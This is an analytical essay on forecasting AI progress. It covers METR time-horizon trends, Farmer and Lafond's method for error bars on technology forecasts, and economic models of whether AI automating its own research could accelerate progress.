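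This is mainly an argument about effects. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They say neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. They also consider technical progress more predictable than its social effects, and call the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 technical predictions "eerily accurate". People who cite the essay as a forecast of slow progress in capability are therefore misreading it.

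Narayanan and Kapoor do, however, question the usual evidence of rapid progress. They argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods, which people mistake for progress in applications. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam gives too much weight to legal knowledge, which is a strength of language models, and too little to a lawyer's practical skills. Exam results will therefore exaggerate a model's ability to do a lawyer's job.

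The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that scores 80% on a test might solve the same 80% of the tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task one time in five. A business can plan around failures only if it knows which tasks the agent will fail. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To reach 90%, it has to make about a tenth as many errors per step.

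Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) examined a more ambitious demonstration in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Google had claimed that a team of agents built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long. Google did not publish the agents' code or any check on whether they had copied it from existing systems, and it did not make clear how much people had intervened. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

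These gaps between test results and useful work are real, but they don't show that useful capability grows slowly. If agents always became reliable enough for a task two years after they first completed it in a test, useful capability would grow as fast as test results, with a two-year delay. Narayanan and Kapoor would need evidence that the delay is getting longer, which neither the bar exam nor Google's demonstration can provide.

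### Chess and open-ended work

Narayanan and Kapoor also think relatively few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations are so severe that AI can far surpass people. In the guide, they attribute the success of chess programs to their huge amounts of calculation. They argue that forecasting elections needs much less calculation, and that a trained team with simple software can already get close to the irreducible error, the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from the available data. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform such teams at geopolitical forecasting, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

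The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a related reason in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI. Chess is deterministic and both players can see the whole board, so a program can look many moves ahead. Most human decisions involve more complexity and less information. Some readers objected that this was too simple, citing Go and the video game StarCraft. StarCraft is the harder case for Lee, because its players can't see everything their opponents do. But it still has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise by playing it over and over, whereas a manager can't run the same company a million times to see which strategy works.

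Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI forecast *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that evolution had no reason to make people as good as possible at forecasting, so it is probably possible to forecast better than people do. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they don't regard human ability as fixed by biology, because people become better forecasters through training, data and tools, including AI. In the crossing formula, that raises h, the rival's own rate of improvement.

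The disagreement is about how far AI can surpass people, which is separate from how fast it catches up with them. Even if the best possible forecaster is only slightly better than a trained team, AI could take two years or 50 to go from hopeless to nearly that good. Chess programs are now far better than the best human players, but that doesn't show how much better than people anything could be at management or law.

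### The case for putting AI among the fastest technologies

Critics of this approach can accept Smil's figures and the survey and still expect AI to improve quickly. AI is software that runs on microchips, and the survey found most of the fastest-improving technologies in software and microchips. The average for all technologies is therefore the wrong place to start a forecast, just as the average speed of all vehicles would be a poor estimate of a jet's speed.

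They can also cite figures for AI itself. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That is faster than the survey's fastest domain if the domain's rate is ordinary annual growth (3.3-fold a year), but slower if the rate is k (9.9-fold). Altman's estimate that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year would match or beat the fastest domain on either reading. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are skeptical of fast forecasts, noted in an older post that OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a version of GPT-3.5 but only 15 cents for the more powerful GPT-4o mini, a 133-fold difference.

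Computing power, however, is an input. A more efficient engine does more work with the same fuel, while a company that trains a model with five times the computing power may just have bought five times as many chips. If a dollar buys 41% more computing power each year, which is a doubling every two years, spending must grow about 3.2-fold for total computing power to grow 4.5-fold in a year. Most of the increase would then come from larger budgets.

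The falling price of a fixed capability is closer to an efficiency gain, because buyers get the same result for less. The nearest counterpart in Smil's list is the energy needed to make a ton of steel, which takes 40 years to halve, while the price of a fixed AI capability halves in under four months at Altman's rate. But steelmakers' energy use is a physical quantity, while the price of AI also depends on profit margins, competition and how much money companies are willing to lose to attract customers. Prices per token can also mislead, because a model that costs a tenth as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens costs the same per answer. The computing power needed to reach a fixed test score would be a better match for engine efficiency, because it excludes budgets and margins.

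None of these adjustments could plausibly turn a tenfold annual fall into Smil's 1.7%, so the cost of existing AI capabilities has not followed the pattern of steel. But this doesn't show how soon models will do things that no model can do yet. Falling prices can speed that up by making research cheaper, but a company could keep cutting the price of today's abilities for years while its best model hardly improved.

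## The view that AI's own trend should be extended, with error bars learned from other technologies

METR's measurements of AI go back to models from 2019, so a forecaster can extend AI's own trend. The forecaster can then use data on solar panels, transistors and other products only to estimate how far off such forecasts usually are after one, five or 20 years.

Forecasters who hold this view take their growth rate from AI's own trend, so they don't have to choose between Smil's 1.5% a year and the patent survey's 19%. They still have to show that trends in other technologies were predictable, and that AI's trend is enough like them to have similar errors.

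### Forecasting 53 technologies from past dates

The best-developed version of the method is in Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They gathered cost records for 66 products, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each product and each possible starting year, they calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous six years, extended it for up to 20 years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

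Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock.

The drift, μ, is the technology's usual yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The shock is random, with a standard deviation of K. If K is 0.1, costs are within about 10% of the expected figure in two years out of three.

Farmer and Lafond model prices as a random walk, in which shocks last. Suppose a shortage leaves a material 20% more expensive than its trend. A forecast from a straight line fitted to the whole record would put next year's price back near the line. In their model, the price stays 20% higher than the old trend and resumes its usual decline from there. They found that this produced more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

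Errors therefore grow with time. Suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The first τ comes from future shocks. Each year adds one independent shock, so their total variance grows in proportion to time. This variance would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift exactly.

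The τ²/m term comes from misestimating the drift. A forecaster who misjudges the yearly rate by 2 percentage points will be off by about 20 points after ten years, so the error grows in proportion to time, and the squared error grows in proportion to time squared. A longer historical record reduces this error. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record.

The fraction in front is needed because the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same short record. The fraction is 1.67 with six yearly changes and 1.15 with 16. With three or fewer, the expected squared error is infinite.

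| Years ahead | Squared error with 5 yearly changes | Squared error with 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 60 | 19 |
| 20 | 200 | 52 |

The squared errors grew over time much as the formula predicts, but were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast improvement tended to be followed by another. Once they allowed for it, the predicted and actual errors agreed well for forecasts of up to 20 years.

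For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly price changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a K of 0.15. Continuing that trend from $0.82 per watt in 2013 gives about $0.15 in 2030. They estimated about a 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. They could estimate this because they had seen how often similar forecasts failed for other products.

Farmer and Lafond's error bars are probably still too narrow for a technology whose future is unknown. They dropped 13 products whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which products to drop. Progress was also slightly slower than they forecast at long range, though the evidence for this comes only from forecasts more than 11 years ahead, where the data are thin.

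### Faster technologies are noisier

Farmer and Lafond also found that products with faster-falling costs had larger shocks. Their straight-line fit is

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × rate,

where the rate is the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. It accounts for 87% of the variation in K between products. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

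| Technology | Rate | Actual K | K from the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Only a few products improved quickly, and they are scattered widely around the line. DNA sequencing was more than three times as noisy as transistors. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve on logarithmic scales, K = 0.51 × rate^0.72, which gives less noise than the line at high rates. The two fits give similar noise estimates for most chemicals but very different ones for a technology improving as fast as AI.

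### Time or production?

Forecasters who extend a cost trend usually follow one of two rules. Under Moore's law, in its general form, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, while under Wright's law they fall by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, and it seems more informative because it explains progress by the fact that people get better at making things with practice.

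Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested both rules on 51 of the same products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They gave Wright's law a large advantage by basing its forecasts on how much of each product was actually made later, but it still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

This happens because production usually grows exponentially, and cumulative production grows even more smoothly. If cumulative production doubles about every two years, a fixed percentage fall in price per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. For solar panels, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.32 a year, and each unit of that rise lowered the logarithm of price by 0.38. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.12 a year in the logarithm of price, which matches the trend Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

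Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production stops growing at its old pace. If cumulative production of solar panels grew half as fast as before, the yearly fall in price would halve under Wright's law and stay the same under Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that production causes the fall in costs. The products they studied also come from published studies of experience curves, which probably favour products whose costs fit such curves well.

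AI forecasters face the same ambiguity. Training computation has grown exponentially alongside measured capability, so the record fits a trend in calendar time and a trend in computation about equally well. If capability follows computation, and computation starts growing half as fast on a logarithmic scale, a forecaster who had expected a 48-fold gain over some period would see only a sevenfold one.

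### How METR extends its trend

METR's forecast uses a trend over calendar time. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated that interval by repeating the analysis 10,000 times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

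Proponents of this view trust the slope of the trend line more than any single point on it. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so an unusually easy set of tasks could raise every model's score together, moving the line up without making it steeper. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the forecast date for a given horizon would be 3.3 doublings later, or a little under two years.

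Kwa and colleagues forecast when models would reach a horizon of one month, which they set at 167 working hours. New employees often start being useful after about that long, so a model with such a horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge that a job requires. Extending the line gives a central date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper's introduction says the interval ends in mid-2031, but its discussion says mid-2030. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 gives a central date of 2027, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

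The dates are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, horizons are four to six times shorter but double at almost the same pace, every 204 days. Models should therefore reach a given horizon at 80% success one to one and a half years later than at 50%.

Kwa and colleagues state that the interval leaves out most of their uncertainty. It does not account for the possibility that the trend will change, or that results on their tasks don't apply to ordinary software work. The interval shows how precisely they measured the past slope, but a forecaster also needs to know how often past slopes continue.

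Others have quoted the trend with less care. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, extend METR's data to 2030 and conclude that AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4", though they add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Their calculation measures the length of tasks, and a task 5,000 times as long need not take 5,000 times the ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. A single figure for 2030 also doesn't show how much the forecast depends on assumptions about error.

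### A worked forecast

The calculation below illustrates how Farmer and Lafond's method would apply to METR's trend. None of these researchers has published it as a forecast.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the full series since 2019, so the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by 1.29 a year. The record covers about six yearly changes, so m is 6. Over three years the logarithm rises by 3.87, and the horizon becomes about 48 times as long. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in the update, at 320 minutes. If the trend continued, its successor three years later could complete tasks of about 250 hours, or a month and a half of full-time work.

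The 95% range for the rise in the logarithm is

3.87 ± 2.57 × K × √(3 + 3²/6).

The square root is 2.12. The 2.57 is the multiplier from Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. It replaces the usual 1.96 because six yearly changes give only a rough estimate of K.

| K | Where it comes from | Growth in three years, 95% range | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | assumed, similar to hard disks | 9-fold to 245-fold | 50 to 1,300 hours |
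| 0.6 | Farmer and Lafond's curved fit | 1.8-fold to 1,300-fold | 10 to 6,700 hours |
| 1.0 | Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit | 0.2-fold to 11,000-fold | 1 to 59,000 hours |

With a K of 1.0, the forecast is almost useless because it ranges from models that can do only an hour's work to models that can do what would take a person nearly 30 years. With a K of 0.3, it is informative because even the bottom of the range is more than a working week. Allowing for autocorrelation would widen that range to between roughly sixfold and 370-fold.

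METR's confidence interval for the slope gives a much narrower range of growth over three years, from 24-fold with a doubling time of 240 days to 97-fold with one of 166 days. The range is narrow because fitting a line assumes that each departure from the trend is temporary, while in a random walk departures accumulate. The random walk better described the products Farmer and Lafond studied.

### Which K to use

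The straight line is not a safe way to estimate K for AI, because it would have to be extended well beyond the data it was fitted to. METR's rate is 1.29, while DNA sequencing, the fastest product in the data, has a rate of 0.84.

The series also measure different things. A technology's cost can rise when raw materials become scarce or demand surges, but METR's trend follows the leading models, so a new model that does worse than an old one doesn't lower it. A range that includes a time horizon one-fifth of today's therefore extends too low. The uncertainty below the central forecast is about how long progress might stall.

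Part of the link between speed and noise may still carry over. Squaring a measure doubles both its growth rate and its K on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio between them is the same for the original and squared measures. For transistors that ratio is 0.48. Applying it to METR's rate gives a K of 0.62, close to that of the curved fit.

A forecaster could estimate K from the scatter in METR's own data instead of borrowing it from other technologies. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of GPT-2, released in February 2019, at two seconds. METR gives 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Between successive models on this list, the horizon grew by an average of 3.1-fold, 4.3-fold and 9.4-fold a year. Treating the differences between these rates as random shocks gives a K of about 0.6. Including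 every record-setting model in METR's table raises K to 0.9, mostly because measurement error has a large effect over the short gaps between some releases. The best horizon doubled in under two months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, but their confidence intervals overlap.

These are crude estimates from very few models, but they make 0.3 look optimistic. A K of about 0.6 has more support. At that value, a forecaster could be fairly confident that horizons will grow over three years but could say little about how much.

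The differences also don't look random, since growth was faster in each period than in the one before. If the underlying rate has risen, a model with a constant drift treats the increase as noise, which makes the range too wide and the centre too low. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. METR's own doubling time since 2024 is 88.6 days, which would mean about 5,300-fold growth in three years if it continued. But two years of data are too few for Farmer and Lafond's formula to give an expected error.

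### Smooth progress and the mathematics olympiad

Forecasts of this kind assume that AI will keep improving without large jumps. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made the best-known case for that assumption. He argues that before a machine does something extremely well, other machines will usually do it slightly less well, because many developers compete to improve any ability that has obvious value. A large jump would mean that all of them had missed an easy gain.

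Smooth progress can be fast. Christiano expected progress to be smooth and also expected powerful AI to take a long time, and a comment on one of his posts suggests that this is why people came to conflate the two beliefs.

In November 2021, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the smooth view, looked for a prediction they disagreed on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and an 8% chance that one would win a gold medal. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would have the ability by the end of 2025 at more than 16%.

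Christiano's figure was only partly based on a trend. According to a note on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he began below 4% and raised his estimate after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. The deadline was also unclear, according to the note, because he and Yudkowsky sometimes referred to the 2025 contest and sometimes to the end of the year.

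On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that its AI had won gold, according to a forum comment posted that day. Christiano accepted that the prediction had come true. He had given it an 8% chance, so he had clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve at competition mathematics.

The olympiad result is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's broader view. Yudkowsky had given gold a 16% chance, only twice Christiano's 8%, so someone who had considered the two equally reliable beforehand should afterwards favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano had agreed in advance to credit him with one bit of evidence, which is the same ratio. Christiano had also written that success at the olympiad might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

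The result doesn't show that progress came in a jump, either. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that the experimental models did not solve the hardest problem, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance apparently did not occur. Models already on sale had also done reasonably well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the best of four attempts counted, solved one problem of medium difficulty and earned substantial partial credit on two easier ones. A medal depends on a points threshold, so a model that improves steadily can go from no medal to gold with a few more correct answers.

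### A forecast that soon looked too low

A more direct test began in January 2026, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's time horizon for the end of that year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours by December, and that she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. She put a 20% chance on less than 15 hours and 20% on more than 40. In Farmer and Lafond's model, with six years of data, a range that wide corresponds to a K of about 0.5.

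Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Its predecessor had come out two and a half months earlier, and the long-run trend would have added less than two hours in that time. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, decided her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

The measurement alone doesn't prove Cotra wrong, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the roughly seven hours that the old trend predicted. She also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and agents had completed some precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. The forecast covers the whole of 2026, so it can't be given a final score yet. METR may also be unable to settle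 it, because Planned Obsolescence warns that suitable tasks that long will be hard to create.

A result of 100 hours would be more surprising with a smaller K. If the long-run trend continues for a year from 320 minutes, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 95% range of 8 to 45 hours with a K of 0.3, and about 4 to 100 hours with a K of 0.6. If Cotra's revised guess is correct, the range for a K of 0.3 will prove too low in its first year.

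Forecasts of general AI have moved in the same direction. O'Neill and colleagues report that in 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, put the first general AI system in 2062. By April 2026 the median was 2032. The question is still unresolved, so the change shows that forecasters revised their views, but not that the newer date is right. Many of them may also have relied on judgement rather than extending a trend.

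In each of these cases, people expected slower AI progress than the later evidence suggested, while Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts tended to overestimate progress slightly. The AI cases are few, and people are more likely to write about forecasts that missed. The 1995 chess extrapolation, which correctly predicted when a program would pass Kasparov, used 30 years of ratings. METR's series covers about seven years, so errors in estimating its rate will soon matter more than the shocks.

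## The view that AI breaks the pattern by speeding up its own development

METR's trend comes mostly from years in which people did nearly all the research behind each new model. People also did nearly all the research behind engines and chess programs. A more efficient engine did not make engineers better at designing engines, and a stronger chess program was no better at writing chess programs. If an AI system can do AI research, each improvement to the system also makes it a better researcher. Forecasters who hold this view expect progress to be faster than past rates, including AI's own, once AI systems do much of the research.

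I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, in a passage quoted in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky framed this as a question about returns, asking how much more intelligent an AI becomes by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he also rejected forecasts based on the computing power of the human brain, because a machine may use computing power quite differently.

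Part of the argument is that AI could greatly increase the number of top researchers. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought told Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that the biggest innovations in AI may come from fewer than a hundred top researchers. A company whose AI matched those people could run thousands or millions of copies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar argument about research in general. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as people's. Suppose AI now does 1% as much research as people do, and each year human research grows 4% while AI research grows tenfold. Total research rises by 13% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third. AI would therefore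 seem unimportant until shortly before it did most of the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

Their argument doesn't depend entirely on AI improving itself, because much of the growth in AI's cognitive work comes from companies buying more chips. Whether progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people is a separate question that takes a model to answer.

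### When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Economists usually start from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of the technology. For AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. R is research effort, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ describes how much the growth rate rises immediately when developers add effort. If λ is 0.5, developers need four times the effort to double the growth rate, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves by the time the technology is four times as good. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research.

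For an engine, R depends on how many engineers companies hire. Progress is steady when the growth in effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A,

which means the technology grows r times as fast as research effort. With an r of 0.5, engines improve by 2.5% a year if the number of engineers grows by 5% a year. If companies stop adding engineers, progress slows.

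Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research those chips can do. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β).

As AI improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, falls if r is below 1, and stays constant if r is exactly 1. The two runs below both start with a doubling time of 12 months and have a β of 0.5.

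| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken if r = 1.5 | Time taken if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3rd | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| 5th | 6 months | 24 months |
| 7th | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| 9th | 3 months | 48 months |
| All nine (512-fold gain) | 5.0 years | 19.9 years |

In the faster run, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into the 16 months after the ninth. Real systems can't improve infinitely, so the equation must stop applying before then. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that friction typically slows such growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. The report considers it unknown when AI research would slow in this way.

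*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that people often merge. In the paper, "intelligence explosion" means that capabilities become infinite in finite time, while "self-sustaining acceleration" means that progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Such acceleration can be temporary, because λ and β may change as the technology improves.

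### Returns to research in older fields

AI has not yet taken over its own research, so nobody can observe r for that case. Forecasters estimate it from fields where people did the research. They reject how fast older technologies improved as a guide to AI, but still use those technologies to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The best-known evidence is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), this evidence implies an r of about 0.32 for the whole US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%. If AI research had similar returns, progress would fade once human effort stopped growing, even if AI did all the work.

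Erdil and colleagues fitted the same data with a model that allows for random variation and got an r of about 0.25. But they could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and his co-authors measured it, had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data gave about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent observations would.

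Chess provides better data. Erdil and colleagues studied the open-source engine Stockfish from 2013 to 2024, using 255 measurements of its strength. They converted Elo gains into efficiency gains, treating about 99 points as a doubling, and measured research effort by how many tests Stockfish's developers ran each day. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% range, roughly 0.5 to 1.1, includes 1, so we can't tell from the chess record whether progress would speed up or slow down if an engine did its own research.

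A simpler method gives a very different r of 2.4, by dividing the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in the number of tests (23%). That calculation is valid only when progress and effort have settled into steady growth, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

The number of tests is also an odd measure of research effort here, because it reflects how much computing time developers used to check ideas, not how many people had ideas or how good the ideas were. AI systems doing research would mainly add ideas, so the Stockfish estimate may be of little use for predicting the effect of more ideas.

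Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software. These include SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error.

| Software | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
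| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Only SAT solvers have a range entirely above 1. For each of the four, the researchers had a single figure for long-run progress, and they measured effort by counting published authors. They warn that with so little data they can't test whether the equation fits. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. The estimates above are compatible with this claim but too uncertain to establish it.

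Progress could still be very rapid if r were slightly below 1. With the Stockfish values for λ and β, the growth rate falls by only 6% each time efficiency doubles. After a 100,000-fold gain, AI would still be improving at 38% of its initial rate. Automation might also bring a large one-time increase in research effort. A thousandfold increase would make the growth rate 15 times as high. If efficiency had been tripling every year, it would then rise 100,000-fold in about 14 months, even though growth would be slowing throughout.

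Situational Awareness forecasts that AI will compress a decade of algorithmic progress, a gain of at least 100,000-fold, into a year or less. But the forecast assumes that a thousand times as many AI researchers would produce a thousand times as much research effort.

### Whether experiments limit the loop

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other training that never reached a public product. If a company adds more AI researchers but no chips for experiments, many of their ideas will have to wait to be tested.

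How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, 1% more of any input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, so 1% more researchers would raise effort by about a third of 1%.

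If the one-third share stayed fixed, a thousand times as many researchers would increase research effort only tenfold. With the Stockfish value for λ, progress would be 2.5 times as fast instead of 15 times. Self-sustaining acceleration would also require a much higher r, above 3, because research effort would rise only with the cube root of AI's efficiency. Of the fields in the table, only SAT solvers have a central estimate that high.

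The share might not stay fixed. Extra researchers would soon add almost nothing if experiments were indispensable, but much more if clever analysis could replace most experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and experiments can replace each other at AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

Some discoveries may also be useful only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would raise capability only once developers had bigger computers, so even excellent methods invented by AI could make little difference until new data centres opened.

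Uneven progress could have a similar effect. Suppose training consists of two necessary steps, each using half the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that step eventually required no computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other step.

Supporters of the feedback argument can reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. METR interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An AI that chose ideas better could therefore get more from the same chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reports that in April 2026 the model Claude Mythos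 Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

More efficient algorithms also let developers run more experiments on the same chips, if small experiments are informative. Better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on chips, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger economic loop to work more slowly. AI could loosen the limit in these ways, but none of the evidence shows by how much.

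### How strong the loop was in 2026

People still do or direct much of AI research, so a better model doesn't yet raise research effort in proportion to its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, the increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

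They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and computing power for experiments had all been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the ECI, which rises by 6.5 points each time the computing power used in training grows 2.7-fold. Algorithmic efficiency should have the same effect, since it does the work of extra computing power. Each additional ECI point must then raise research effort by

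1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual productivity gain per ECI point was probably below 15%. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 ECI points since early 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have meant a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

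The 9% figure could easily be too high. It relies on staff judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also point out that faster staff don't speed up research by the same factor, because research needs more than labour. But 9% is an average over more than a year of improvement, and the latest points may have added more than the first.

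The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of that growth. The calculations below put some of these estimates into their formula, keeping the growth of research effort at threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
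|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

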